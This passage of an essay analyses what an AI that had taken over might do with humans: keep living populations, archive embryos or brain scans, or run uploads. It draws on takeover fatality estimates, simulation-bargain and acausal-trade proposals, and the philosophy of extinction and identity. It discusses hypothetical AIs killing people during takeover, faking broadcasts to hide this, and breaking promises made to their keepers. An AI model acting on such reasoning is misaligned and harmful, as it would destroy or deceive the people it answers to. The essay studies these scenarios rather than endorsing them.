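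A successor could make the archive more independent instead. It could put copies in many places, each with its own simple machinery for revival, and test them periodically. It could also keep spare copies of itself switched off and out of contact, which might be better at repairing it than humans are. These measures work against a flood or a solar storm but are less reliable against a mistake in the successor's design or reasoning. The successor would probably build the same mistake into the spares and the revival machines, whereas the faults humans have did not come from it.

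An archive would also survive some disasters that living people might not, such as an epidemic. If each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of losing both is 1% if they fail independently, but still 10% if whatever destroys one always destroys the other. A careful successor might therefore want both, just as farmers are usually advised to keep a gene bank alongside the herd. An archive is so small that adding one to a living population would take few extra resources.

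### Thousands or billions

A successor with good reason to keep some humans alive might not need all of them. Conservation biologists try to estimate a species' *minimum viable population*, the smallest number likely to survive for a long time. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin suggested 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep enough genetic variation for the species to keep adapting. In 2014 Richard Frankham, Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook argued that both figures should be at least doubled.

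These are *effective* sizes. The effective size of a population is the size of an idealised, randomly breeding population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate, and it is usually well below the number of individuals. If the effective size is *N*, the share of variation lost in each generation is

1 / (2*N*)

A population with an effective size of 50 loses 1% of its genetic diversity per generation and about a third over forty generations, which is roughly a thousand years for humans. A population with an effective size of 500 loses about 4% in the same time.

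A small population can die out from a run of bad years as well as from genetic problems. In 2007 Lochran Traill and colleagues compiled published estimates of the population a species needs to survive. The estimates covered 212 species, most of them allowed for such chance events, and the median was about 4,200 individuals. Estimates for humans come mainly from people who plan voyages to other stars. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated in 2018 that a crew of 98 could sustain itself for 6,300 years if it followed strict rules about who had children with whom. The anthropologist Cameron Smith thought a few hundred people would be far too few even for a 150-year voyage, and recommended 40,000.

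Smith's figure of 40,000 people is hundreds of times higher than the other, but it is only one in 200,000 of the people now alive. At ten tons per person, their habitat would weigh 400,000 tons, about as much as the largest ore ships can carry. The successor could manage with fewer people if it had frozen embryos to restore any lost genetic variation.

The successor might want more people for other reasons. Forty thousand people could not keep all of the world's roughly 7,000 languages in use, but a community of 1,000 speakers for each language would take 7 million people, still less than a tenth of one percent of humanity. The successor might also need billions of humans at short notice. A population of 40,000 growing at 2% a year, about as fast as the world's population has ever grown, would take around 600 years to reach eight billion, so only a successor that might need billions sooner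 would have this reason to keep billions now.

If the successor wanted humans as a precaution against its own failure, it would do better to keep them in several places. Ten self-sufficient communities of 40,000, on different continents, would be hard to wipe out all at once, and would hold one in 20,000 of the people now alive. But they would need a habitable Earth, and the successor would have to let as much sunlight reach the planet for 400,000 people as for eight billion. Having done that, it would save few additional resources by getting rid of everyone else, so its decision might depend mostly on how dangerous it thought billions of people could be.

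## If humans are kept for the sake of trust or trade, would copies do?

Some reasons for a successor to keep humans depend more on how others would respond to its treatment of them than on what humans can do for it. A successor will probably build further AI systems, and it cannot fully control any that it sends to other stars, because its orders would take years to arrive. If it spares its own makers, those systems may follow the precedent and spare it. It may also have promised humans safety in return for their help. Other powerful agents, such as a rival AI or an alien civilisation, might be more willing to trust a successor that had not wiped out a weaker party. Somebody who cares about humans might pay it to keep them alive. Finally, it might be inside a simulation whose makers are watching how it treats humans and will reward it for treating them well.

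The successor and its trading partner never have to meet. Suppose two civilisations are too far apart to exchange a message, and one values living humans while the other values paperclips. Each understands minds like the other's well enough to predict what they will do. If each predicts that the other will make some of what it values only in return for the same, both have a reason to cooperate, although neither will ever see what the other makes. Writers on decision theory call this *acausal trade*.

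In all these cases, whether a copy will do depends on what the audience for the successor's conduct counts as sparing someone. Suppose you pay a neighbour to look after your cat for a year, and you come home to find the cat gone and a tissue sample in the freezer. However good the sample is, whether the neighbour has earned the money depends on what you were paying for. Similarly, the audience might regard archiving people as killing them, be content with brain scans that nobody ever runs, or accept copies only if they are running and well treated.

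### Selling the scans

In a 2022 post on decision theory, Soares considered an AI that wants only paperclips and is about to kill everyone. It might scan people's brains and keep the scans, in case it later met an advanced civilisation willing to give it some paperclips for them. Friendly aliens might buy the scans and give the scanned people a small part of their territory to live in. Soares thinks humans might do the same if they built an AI that shared their values and then met another AI that had wiped out its creators.

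The substitution objection succeeds for trade, because the archive is what the AI sells. Scans are even better merchandise than living people, because the AI can transmit them at the speed of light and sell the same scans more than once.

Aliens who regard archiving as killing might still buy the scans, because the people would already be dead by the time the aliens arrived and only the scans would be left to rescue. Aliens who valued only running copies could buy the scans and run them. To give the AI a reason to keep people alive, buyers would have to pay more for living people or refuse to buy scans at all, as some governments refuse to pay ransoms. The AI would also have to expect this before it killed anyone.

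Soares described the sale as humans losing everything and then relying on the competence and compassion of strangers. In a reply to David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), he added that many other parties might bid for the scans, and that few of them would be friendly to humanity. He therefore expected the fate of the people in the scans to be weird rather than nice.

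### Paying for people to stay alive

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt is more hopeful that some humans would survive. If AIs badly defied their developers' intentions and seized effectively all power, he would expect about half of the people now alive to die, with around a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

The 25% has three main parts. Greenblatt gives a 15% chance that industrial growth kills everyone as a side effect, for example by boiling the oceans. He adds about 4% for AIs that want to kill people or do something equally bad to them, and about 5% for the struggle for power itself. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another quarter of humanity to the expected death toll.

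Industrial growth would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent it, but Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a small one. They might care slightly about humans, or aliens they meet or partners in acausal trade might pay them to keep humans alive. He doesn't estimate how much of the 85% comes from payment. He argues that a tiny fraction of powerful beings might pay enough, even if most had better uses for their resources. The AIs would also have to take such offers seriously, and he doesn't think it's obvious that they would. A small payment would also do little to protect people during the takeover, when killing them might make the AIs' victory more certain.

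One commenter on Greenblatt's notes doubted that a small motive would have any effect. The commenter argued that if you valued a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, you would buy only peaches rather than devote 1% of your shopping to apples. Greenblatt replied that by a small motive he meant one strong enough to make the AI give up a billionth of its resources. Outside payment avoids this difficulty, because you would have a good reason to keep an apple if somebody offered you a crate of peaches for doing so.

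Whoever compensates the AIs for keeping humans still has to decide what to ask for. Greenblatt thinks that leaving the Earth intact would probably use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually reach, mostly by delaying their expansion. Moving people into a shelter and wrecking the planet would use less, and keeping people only as uploads (emulations made from brain scans) might use about a trillionth. Someone content with uploads could therefore offer perhaps a thousandth of what preserving the Earth would require.

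Greenblatt's own figures also depend on a judgment about which uploads count as survivors. He counts uploading as death if the person did not consent and would not be fine with it on reflection. An AI that uploaded everyone against their will could therefore cause extinction by his definition, even if all the uploads were running. Someone who counted every upload as a survivor would have to give lower figures, even with the same expectations about what AIs will do.

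### A test inside a simulation

Matolcsi imagines that humans one day build a superintelligence that shares their values, and settle a large part of the universe. He proposes that they use a small part of it to run many simulations of societies on the verge of building advanced AI. Whenever a simulated AI takes over, they check whether it rewrites its own code so that it can never harm humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does, they reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it doesn't, the best it can expect is a server to run on. The AI has to rewrite its code before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is simulated.

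An AI that has just taken over the real world would be in the same position as the simulated ones. By sparing humans, it would give up one planet if its world was real and gain ten if it was simulated. Matolcsi traces the basic idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Matolcsi's own version is unusually specific about what he would reward.

Matolcsi would give the AI the full ten planets for leaving humans alone, reduced in proportion to how many people it killed while taking over. He would still give two if it permanently left some humans alive and free, or if it found it necessary to kill everyone physically but ran uploads of them, as long as the uploads had experiences like those of the originals. He offers nothing for scans that nobody runs.

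These prices make it possible to work out which option the AI would choose. Let *s* be the chance, in its view, that it is in a simulation. Let *L* be the payment for living humans and *U* the payment for uploads. In the real world, keeping living humans costs *c* and keeping uploads costs *u*. The AI should prefer living humans to uploads if

*s*(*L* − *U*) > (1 − *s*)(*c* − *u*)

Matolcsi's figures put *L* at ten planets, *U* at two and *c* at one. If running uploads means giving up a thousandth as much as leaving the Earth alone, as Greenblatt's rough estimates suggest, the AI should leave humans alive when *s* is above about one in 9. When *s* is between about one in 2,000 and one in 9, its best option is to kill everyone and run the uploads, assuming the simulators accepted that this was necessary. Below one in 2,000, it should ignore the offer.

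The price for uploads reduces the protection of living humans very little. Without that price, the AI would spare them if *s* were above one in 11, so the price changes their outcome only if *s* is between one in 11 and one in 9. Over a much wider range of *s*, people who would otherwise have got nothing are uploaded.

But a planet may be far less than the AI would give up. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. Allowing for aliens who might settle some of the space first, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of what it could have reached. That is still vastly more than ten planets, and he says the simulators should pay more if the AI cares about the loss. By the same formula, the *difference* between the payments for living humans and for uploads, not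 just the payment for living humans, has to cover the delay, unless scanning everyone would take just as long. If *s* were one half, the difference would have to exceed what the AI lost by waiting for living people instead of uploading them.

### Would the payers accept a later revival?

Soares objected that the hidden simulators were unnecessary. If they would pay an AI two stars for giving one to its makers, they could get the same result by openly buying the makers from it for one star and giving them the other to live on. The scheme then amounts to selling people to aliens, and an AI that expects such buyers needs only to save copies of its makers.

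Soares later gave up some of his other objections after a private discussion with Matolcsi. He had thought simulators would find it hard to work out which AIs real civilisations build, but he came to accept that they could watch for young civilisations in their own territory and wait until one was about to launch an AI. He still thought a sale was the clearest way to understand the arrangement. Matolcsi replied that simulations would also protect people whose AI eventually discovered that no friendly aliens were within reach.

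An AI that scanned everyone and stored the scans would be well prepared for a buyer, who arrives later and takes whatever the AI has kept. But it would fail the test set by Matolcsi's simulators, who watch what it does now.

Other objections questioned whether the payers would want this trade. Soares suggested that they might instead run *rescue simulations*, recreating the dead on their own computers without having to deal with the AI that killed them. Another commenter under Matolcsi's post was not sure that he should prefer saving humanity elsewhere to recreating the Earth as a reserve in his own universe, which seemed much easier. He would also be surprised if an AI left the present population alive, though he thought it might do some quick brain scans and revive humanity a few years later.

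Payers who are satisfied with copies have little reason to pay an AI to keep anyone alive, because they can buy scans later or try to make their own people. Someone who wants copies of these particular people but cannot reconstruct them from far away would have a reason to pay, but only for scans. The payers who would buy survival are mostly those who regard archiving as killing. A reader of Soares's earlier post similarly argued that aliens who thought a person's identity depends on physical continuity would have a reason to pay for bodies as well as minds.

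Matolcsi is a trading partner of this kind. He makes the offer because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed, and he admits that the more utilitarian part of him thinks it a bad bargain, since it gives up several planets to save one. He expects to feel less strongly about it once he and his friends are safe and a million years have passed, so he wants to commit himself now. Some commenters doubted that a promise made today could bind his future self. One compared it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever became rich. Matolcsi answered that the adult would usually keep a vow to spend only a hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures. That seems fair for a vow that small, but a young AI would have to guess whether anyone had kept one.

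### Impressing strangers

James Miller and his colleagues argue in a 2023 letter that a successor could spare humans and respect their property to show other powerful agents that it was safe to deal with. Keeping scans of people would do little to show respect for their property, since storing a scan of a homeowner would not give back the house. A rival that wanted to know whether its own possessions were safe would look at what had happened to human ones.

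The letter also claims that aliens might be able to tell survivors from recreated humans, perhaps because they had picked up our radio signals or were already watching Earth. If so, a successor that killed everyone could not hide the killing by reviving some people before visitors arrived. Chakrabarti extends the claim to aliens who only observe humans from a distance.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of all successors spare their makers, while the other half kill them but keep archives and revive a few people whenever a visitor approaches. If visitors can't tell revived people from survivors, meeting humans gives them no evidence either way, and they remain 50% confident that the successor spared its makers. If they recognise revived people nine times in ten, meeting humans who pass the inspection raises their confidence to about 91%. Good copies would therefore make real survivors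 less valuable as evidence.

Distance might help the visitors learn that human activity had stopped. Matolcsi thinks that any aliens spreading through space are probably at least 100 million light years away. A ship travelling there at 99% of the speed of light would arrive about a million years after the light and radio waves that left Earth at the same time. In principle the aliens could have seen human activity stop, because the successor could not call those signals back. But the signals would be extraordinarily faint by then, and the successor could have kept sending imitation broadcasts for as long as it liked after taking over.

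Even living humans may be only modest evidence of a successor's good character. An action shows that someone is trustworthy if a cheat would not bother to do it. But if leaving the Earth alone takes only a billionth of a successor's resources, a dishonest successor would do it too if it expected to gain more than that from a stranger's trust. Sparing humans therefore does more to prevent a bad reputation than to earn a good one.

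An archive would earn the successor the bad reputation among strangers who see archiving as killing. Strangers who accept scans would have no complaint about how people were treated, whatever they thought about the houses, and the successor would save nearly all of the billionth. Strangers who accept only well-treated emulations would need a way to check the treatment. Asking the emulations would not be enough, because whoever runs an emulation can edit what it says.

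### Precedents and promises

Buyers care about what the successor has to offer when they arrive. Its own creations, and the people it made promises to, would judge what it did. For them, a copy is a poorer substitute, because having one to show afterwards doesn't change what happened.

Chakrabarti presents the precedent as a norm that AI systems do not eliminate their creators "absent overridingly strong reasons". Each generation would have a reason to follow it, since it might have something to fear from the next. A successor AI that archived humans would set an example for the AIs it creates. If they regard archiving as killing, they would learn from that example that they may kill their makers. If they think a scan can replace the original, they may scan and store the successor too.

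Even if a successor's own creations would accept copies as substitutes, the successor has a reason not to set the example of replacing living humans with copies, because its creations could later treat it the same way. A mind that runs on computers might not object to storage as such, since somebody could restart it later exactly where it had stopped, but it would make no paperclips while stored. It would be hardly better off if its creations accepted only running copies and kept it running on a small server, with no control over anything.

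However, the same reasoning also counts against sparing humans in the way most of these writers have in mind. A successor that takes almost everything and leaves humans one planet sets a precedent for its own creations to do the same to it. That precedent still has some value to the successor, because one planet's worth of paperclips is better than none. But it would prefer a precedent of creations leaving their makers in charge, and to set that one it would have to leave humans in charge.

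For the precedent to work, the AI's creations would also have to know what it did to humans and see their own position as similar. They might think that a slow biological species was a special case. An AI that could build systems that reliably obeyed it would not need the precedent. Matolcsi thinks an AI would be wise to learn how to build such systems before it builds anything smarter than itself.

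A promise is harder to satisfy with a copy, because its meaning depends on what both sides understood when they made it. If an AI said "help me and I will let you live", most people would not have thought that "live" included being stored as a file. Some might have, since several hundred people have already had themselves preserved in the hope of revival. Others might agree to become emulations if somebody ran them and treated them well. A successor that wanted to keep its word would therefore have to ask people individually. Anyone who willingly accepted a copy would release it from its promise to them, but it would still be bound to the rest. If even a few thousand of those remaining had been promised a life on Earth, it would have to keep the planet habitable.

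This assumes that the AI has a reason to keep its word, and Soares argues that it usually wouldn't have one. He imagines a paperclip-making AI locked in a box, which offers its keeper half the universe in return for its freedom. The keeper doesn't fully understand how the AI works and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is honest, but accepts because an expected quarter of the universe is good enough. But the keeper would also have released a dishonest AI that looked the same, and that AI would end up with twice as many paperclips. The AI has a reason to keep its promise only if the keeper can tell whether it will, and would release it only if so. Soares thinks that people who understood an AI that well could probably build one that was good to them without a bargain.

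Living people could at least object if the successor broke its promise, and might refuse to help it again. People in storage could do neither, and whoever ran emulations of them could change what they remembered of the agreement. Once everyone had been archived, the successor would have an outside reason to keep its promise only if somebody else knew what it had agreed to.

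## Does a humanity that exists only in storage still exist?

In 2024 an online discussion of how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, talks to the public turned into a dispute about whether AI would kill literally everyone. One participant said that people will reasonably ask whether this is true, so anyone who claims it should be able to defend it. Another replied that an AI might keep some people as brain scans and do whatever it liked to them, but that most people would consider this as bad as killing everyone and the difference a quibble. A third thought the difference mattered, partly because the critics had been talking about living humans with a solar system or two and fairly decent lives.

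Some of this disagreement was a misunderstanding. One participant suggested that one side was picturing a hard drive of brain states kept for sale to aliens, while the other was picturing a humanity that had mostly survived and was living under surveillance. But clearing that up doesn't settle whether everybody on the hard drive has died. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Soares and Yudkowsky imagine the alien buyers running digital humans in a kind of zoo, and remark that those humans can debate whether "everyone died" was technically true.

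Whether humanity still exists when it is only in storage depends on what "humanity" means. The answer would be little comfort, but it would still matter to anybody who had promised to keep humanity in existence or was paying an AI to do so.

### The species, the people and the civilisation

"Humanity" can mean the biological species *Homo sapiens*, the particular people who are alive, or a civilisation, with languages, institutions and knowledge that each generation learns from the one before. One of these can end while the others continue. Everyone who was alive in 1890 is now dead, but the species and the civilisation still exist.

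In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns uses three imaginary cases to argue that humanity could end even if the species survived. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In the third, everyone lives a wretched life. *Homo sapiens* exists in all three, but she thinks most people would say that humanity had ended. She also discusses the philosopher Johann Frick's case of a world where each generation starts from nothing and never learns that earlier ones existed. Frick says the species survives there but much of what we mean by humanity is lost.

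Her own definition combines human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. An archive of preserved brains would contain at most parts of human bodies, and nobody in it would be reasoning or flourishing. But people under anaesthetic don't reason either, and we still count them as part of humanity. Her definition therefore doesn't settle whether people in storage have kept or lost their abilities.

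Other writers define humanity without requiring human bodies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Toby Ord would include any new moral agents that humans give rise to. On Bostrom's definition, a successor that killed everyone might itself count as humanity, with or without an archive.

"Extinction" is ambiguous too. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, has counted at least six types and described three of them in an article for Salon (2023). *Terminal extinction* happens if our species dies out and never returns. *Final extinction* happens if it does so without leaving successors. *Normative extinction* happens if there are successors but they lack some attribute they ought to have. If AI systems count as successors, they could kill every human without causing final extinction. In *Four Key Concepts in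 Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), Torres also distinguishes *going extinct*, a process, from *being extinct*, the condition that follows. A successor could make the process painless by scanning people in their sleep, but that would not settle whether humanity was then extinct.

Terminal extinction has to last forever, so on the day the last person went into storage, nobody could tell whether it had begun. If the successor revived people ten thousand years later, terminal extinction would not have happened.

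In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt avoids some of this by setting a deadline. He counts a takeover as causing extinction only if every human is dead within 300 years of it. He excludes cases in which people make an informed decision to die out, and he doesn't count humans an AI might later create with no causal link to people alive now. People a successor revived from an archive would have such a link, so he doesn't exclude them. But his definition deals with running uploads and leaves open whether a person is dead while their scan sits unused.

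### Is a species more like a family or more like gold?

The philosophy blog Extinct (2023) notes that most biologists define extinction as the end of a species or reproductive lineage but don't explain what "end" means. That depends on what sort of thing a species is.

In 1974 the biologist Michael Ghiselin argued that a species is an individual, meaning a single thing with a beginning, a history and an end. The philosopher David Hull developed the idea a few years later. On their view, an organism is part of its species by descent, much as a person is part of a family. A stranger who looks exactly like your sister is not part of your family. Hull contrasted species with gold. If every atom of gold disappeared and somebody later made atoms with 79 protons, the new atoms would be gold, whereas a horse normally has to come from horses.

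The alternative view is that a species is a kind, like gold. A kind can lose all its members and later gain new ones, because membership depends only on having the right features.

Whether de-extinction can bring back a lost species depends on how a species is defined, and biologists have more than twenty definitions. To recreate mammoths, someone could breed elephants selectively until they looked like mammoths, edit an elephant's genome, or put the nucleus of a frozen mammoth cell into an elephant's egg. Under definitions based on likeness, all three animals could count as mammoths if the likeness was close enough. Under those that treat a species as a historical individual, the bred elephant and the edited one do not count. The clone does under some of these definitions, since its nuclear DNA came from a mammoth. None of the three counts under definitions that require an animal to live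 alongside other members of its species and be able to breed with them.

People who agree on how a de-extinction project made an animal can still describe the result in four ways: the animal is a copy that doesn't belong to the old species; it belongs to the species, but the species is still extinct; the species has come back from extinction; or the species never went extinct. Odenbaugh, in *Philosophy and ethics of de-extinction*, reviews several arguments, all based on the nature of species, that an extinct species cannot return.

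A humanity that survived only as frozen embryos fits the last description best. If some of the embryos grew up a thousand years later, they would be the children of the people who had produced them, and the line of descent would be unbroken despite the long pause.

A genome stored as text is harder to classify. A successor could make new DNA from the sequence, put it into an egg cell it had built, and get a baby with exactly that genome. The baby is human on the kind view, but this is debatable on the individual view because no physical part of the baby came from a human. Ordinary reproduction also works by copying, though, and you may not have a single atom from your great-grandmother's DNA. A defender of the individual view would have to explain why a cell can continue a line of descent by copying DNA but a sequencing machine and a file cannot.

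The philosopher Julien Delord distinguishes the death of all a species' members from the loss of the information needed to make more. If only a stored human genome remained, humanity would, by his distinction, have died out in the first sense but survived in the second.

### The dire wolves

In April 2025 the Texas company Colossal Biosciences claimed in *Colossal Announces World’s First De-Extinction* (2025) that three dire wolves had been born, a species extinct for over 12,500 years. The company had edited cells from grey wolves. According to Lynch's *Colossal Disinformation*, it made 20 edits in 14 genes, and 15 of those edits copied dire wolf variants. The pups' white coats came from changes known to be safe in grey wolves, because the dire wolf's own versions of some colour genes can make grey wolves deaf or blind.

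Specialists quickly rejected the claim. The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group's *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) pointed out that the two species differ in thousands of genes, and concluded that the pups were neither dire wolves nor adequate stand-ins for them. There was no evidence that the pups resembled dire wolves, whose behaviour is largely unknown. The company's *IUCN SSC Alignment* document refers to "proxy dire wolves", but according to National Geographic the company's website kept presenting them as de-extinct.

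Lynch, an open opponent of the company, objects that if 20 changes could turn one species into another, every human would be a separate species, because any two people differ by about 6 million mutations. This doesn't quite answer the company's claim that an animal counts if it looks and acts like the extinct one. By that standard, the number of changes is irrelevant. The specialists' objection is better because they accept the company's standard for the sake of argument and find that the pups don't meet it.

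Lynch does think de-extinction has happened once. The last Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat called Celia, died in January 2000, but researchers had already frozen some of her skin cells. They put nuclei from these cells into the eggs of domestic goats. Of 439 embryos, one reached birth, and the kid died within minutes. Even a healthy kid would have had no male to breed with. Lynch treats this case differently because preserved cells carry an existing inheritance forward, while the edited wolves only approximate a lost one. He says the same about the northern white rhinoceros, whose two surviving members are both female. Scientists are trying to continue it with stored sperm and eggs, using southern white rhinos as surrogate mothers.

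The dire wolf is therefore a poor guide to what a successor could do with a human archive. Colossal edited the genome of a living relative in 20 places. A successor with complete human genomes would not need to approximate anything, and one with frozen cells could clone them, as researchers did with Celia's, presumably with a better success rate.

### When conservationists declare a species extinct

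The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, the main register of threatened species. According to Discover's *How Do We Know When a Species Is Extinct?*, the IUCN once allowed people to declare a species extinct after 50 years without a sighting. Since the 1990s it has required "no reasonable doubt" that the last individual has died. For calculating extinction risk, the IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* (2025) define extinction as a population of zero, counting individuals of every age. They allow a higher threshold where a tiny population behaves unpredictably. For example, a model that includes only females should count the species as extinct when one female is left.

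A species is *extinct in the wild* if it survives only in captivity, in cultivation or in a population far outside its old range. The Hawaiian crow is in this category, and humans might be too if a successor kept them only in a space habitat.

Until 2019, IUCN rules classed a plant that survived only in a botanic garden as extinct in the wild, but one that survived only in a seed bank could be classed as extinct. Dalrymple (2019), in *Extinct, or ‘just’ extinct in the wild?*, describes how she and Thomas Abeli persuaded the IUCN to change this. A plant or fungus that exists only as seeds or spores can now count as extinct in the wild, and so as still existing. The seeds or spores must be viable and properly stored, and there must be an effective method for growing them into offspring that can reproduce and for returning the species to its habitat.

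The amendment covers only plants and fungi, and conservationists still call the Pyrenean ibex extinct although they had frozen its cells. Extending the rule to humans is speculative, but the result would be fairly clear. A frozen embryo is roughly the closest thing a mammal has to a seed, but once the last woman had died, a bank of embryos would pass the test only if the successor had a working artificial womb. Skin cells would be further from passing, and a genome on a hard disk is not viable at all.

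### Can something stop existing and start again?

To persist is to be the same thing at different times. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Persistence in Time* distinguishes being one and the same thing (numerical identity) from being exactly alike (qualitative identity). Two new copies of a book are exactly alike, but they are two books. The question is whether a humanity restored from storage would be the same humanity or only one exactly like it.

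According to McGinn's *Persistence through Time*, a material object lasts only as long as enough of its particles do and they stay in roughly the same arrangement. Suppose a watchmaker takes a watch apart for cleaning, leaves the pieces on the bench overnight and puts them back together in the morning. By McGinn's rule there seems to be no watch during the night, yet nobody would tell the owner that she was getting a different one back. We can say that the watch existed all night in pieces, or that it stopped existing and then started again, which philosophers call *intermittent existence*. *Ruminations on Intermittent Existence* (Adrian, 2019) explores ways to make sense of the second answer. A third answer, that the morning's watch is a new one made from old parts, is the hardest to believe.

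The more extensively something is rebuilt, the easier it is to believe that the result is a replica. In the late 1960s an American businessman bought London Bridge, and workers rebuilt it in Arizona, using the old granite as facing on a new concrete structure. If they had left the stone in London and worked from the drawings, most people would have called the result a replica.

The frozen embryo is a different case because nobody takes it apart. Its chemistry stops, but its cells stay in place. When a baby was born from the embryo from 1994, people described the embryo as thirty years old, not as a new copy of the old one.

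A tardigrade, an animal usually less than a millimetre long that lives in moss and water, can do something similar as an adult. When its surroundings dry out, it loses nearly all its water, curls up and shows almost no sign of metabolism. Once wet again, it may be walking within hours. Cold can suspend it too. In 2016 Megumu Tsujimoto and colleagues reported reviving tardigrades from Antarctic moss that had been frozen for thirty years, and one of the animals later laid eggs. The biologist David Keilin, who named this condition *cryptobiosis* in 1959, thought that the animal's life stops in this state but that it dies only if something damages its structure.

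Three conditions seem to separate the tardigrade from the replica bridge: its structure stays intact, it can resume what it was doing, and nobody has to rebuild it first. The watch fails the first condition while it lies in pieces overnight, and the watchmaker has to put every part back in place. We probably count it as still existing because its parts survive.

The last condition needs careful reading, because almost nothing restarts without help. Somebody has to thaw a frozen embryo and carry it for nine months. The important question is whether the organisation comes from the thing being restarted or from the helper. A mother supplies warmth, food and oxygen while the embryo does its own growing, whereas a watchmaker has to arrange the parts of the watch.

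The phrase "can resume" is also ambiguous. If the last womb in the world disappeared, a frozen embryo could no longer grow into a person, but it would be strange to say the embryo had stopped existing when nothing inside the freezer had changed. The conditions therefore concern the stored thing itself, not whether it will ever get the help it needs. The IUCN's rule for seeds covers both, which makes sense for people deciding what to rescue.

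### Applying the conditions

The table applies the three conditions to each archive.

| Archive | The species | The people | The civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome files | Not intact as a living thing. Someone must build new cells. New members on the kind view, disputed on the individual view | No. At best a twin who remembers nothing | No |
| Frozen embryos | Meets all three conditions | Only the embryos themselves, not anyone who had grown up | No |
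| Records | No | No. They describe people without keeping their structure | The texts are intact, but nothing resumes without readers |
| Brains preserved with fixative | No. The cells cannot live again, though someone could read their DNA | Structure may be intact, but cannot resume. Someone must build an emulation | Whatever each person knew, if it is readable, but not the relations between people |
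| Brains preserved without fixative | The cells might supply DNA for cloning | Would meet all three if rewarming worked, which nobody has shown for a human brain | As above |
| Brain scans | No | Structure recorded, not kept. Someone must build an emulation | As above |

No single archive meets every criterion. The embryos would continue the species, but everyone who had learned anything would be lost. The scans might preserve what people had learned without preserving the species. A successor could keep the embryos, the scans and the library, but would still have to combine them.

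Civilisation is the hardest thing to suspend, because so much of it consists of people doing things with one another. The Cornish language suggests how a revival from records might go. It died out as a community language around the end of the eighteenth century. In the twentieth, enthusiasts reconstructed it from old plays and other texts, filled the gaps partly from its relatives Breton and Welsh, and argued for decades about spelling. Some children have since grown up speaking it, and in 2010 UNESCO stopped classing it as extinct. It can fairly be called the same language or a careful reconstruction. Either way, it was revived by living people who already spoke another language and lived where their ancestors had spoken Cornish. If every language stopped at once, the successor would have to do that work and decide how to fill the gaps.

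### The case for suspension

Suppose that doctors could cool a person to a standstill and rewarm them unharmed, and that all eight billion of us went into storage for a century to escape some disaster. When we woke up, we would still have our memories, debts and marriages, and nobody would say that humanity had ended and a different one had begun. Surgeons already cool patients in a similar way for short periods during some heart operations, and nobody thinks that those patients die and a replacement wakes up. If people survive an hour in this state, it is hard to see why they would not survive a century.

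This shows that humanity could exist while nothing human was happening. A supporter of storage can then try to extend the argument to worse archives through a series of small steps. In the first case, a few cells in each brain burst during cooling and the doctors repair them. In later cases they repair a tenth of the cells, then half, and finally they have to make every cell anew from a record of where it was. Anyone who accepts the first repair and rejects the last has to say where in the series the person was lost, and no point looks like the right one.

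I don't think a series of small steps settles the matter, since the same reasoning would show that the replica in Arizona, built from drawings, was the original bridge. Repair and replacement can differ even though there may be no exact point at which one becomes the other. But the argument does give some reason to doubt the third condition. If every detail of a person's structure survived and a successor could start it again, it might seem odd for that person's life to depend on how much work this took.

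### The case for an end with good records

On the other side, a genome file or a brain scan, however complete, only describes how to make something, as a recipe does, and the thing it describes doesn't exist until somebody makes it. Archaeologists might one day learn enough about the Minoans to reconstruct a Minoan town down to the smell of the kitchens, but this would not mean that the Minoans had existed all along. Better records allow a better reconstruction without changing what happened to the people.

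Suppose the successor never opens the archive, even though it stays intact until the stars burn out. Nobody stored in it will think, speak or have a child again. Calling this survival means saying that humanity existed for billions of years without anything happening to it. Calling something suspended usually implies that it might start again.

Medical practice gives this argument some support. When a patient or family has refused resuscitation and agreed to donate organs, doctors typically declare death a few minutes after the heart stops. They could sometimes still restart the heart, but no one is going to. Some doctors and ethicists defend the practice by arguing that death requires only a *permanent* stop, which no one will undo, rather than an *irreversible* one, which no one could undo. By that standard, people in an archive are dead if the successor never means to revive them, even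 if it could.

The same standard makes death depend on somebody else's plans. If the successor stored everyone with the firm intention of reviving them, they would count as alive, and they would die when it dropped that intention, even if nothing in the freezer had changed. This is awkward, and doctors adopted their rule to decide when they may take organs, not to say what a person is. Keilin's view of the tardigrade, under which only damage to the structure ends a life, avoids this problem.

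The dispute about intentions makes little difference for most of the archives in the table. Genome files, records and scans are descriptions, and a successor that kept only those would have ended the lives of the people they describe, whatever it meant to do later. On Keilin's view, frozen embryos and people the successor could rewarm are suspended. A brain preserved with fixative is harder to classify because its structure may be complete, but it can never work again. The successor would have to read it and build something else, so the brain seems closer to a very good record than to a sleeping person.

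## If the copies were running, would humanity have survived?

A successor that kept preserved brains could read their structure and use it to build and run emulations. Each emulation would remember a dead person's childhood, ask where that person's children were, and presumably claim to be that person. Whether the claim is true is a separate question from whether humanity exists again. Humanity could continue through emulations even if none of them was a person who had lived before. Conversely, eight billion people might all survive the process but run on separate computers and never meet, which would hardly amount to humanity.

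### The same person or a copy?

On the *psychological view*, you are the same person as someone in the past if you have the right mental links to them. These links include remembering what they did, carrying out what they intended, and keeping much of their character. The links can form a chain, so a woman of eighty who remembers nothing of being six is still the same person as that child if she remembers being forty, at forty remembered being twenty, and so on back to six. An accurate emulation would have such links to the original person, although they would pass through a scanner.

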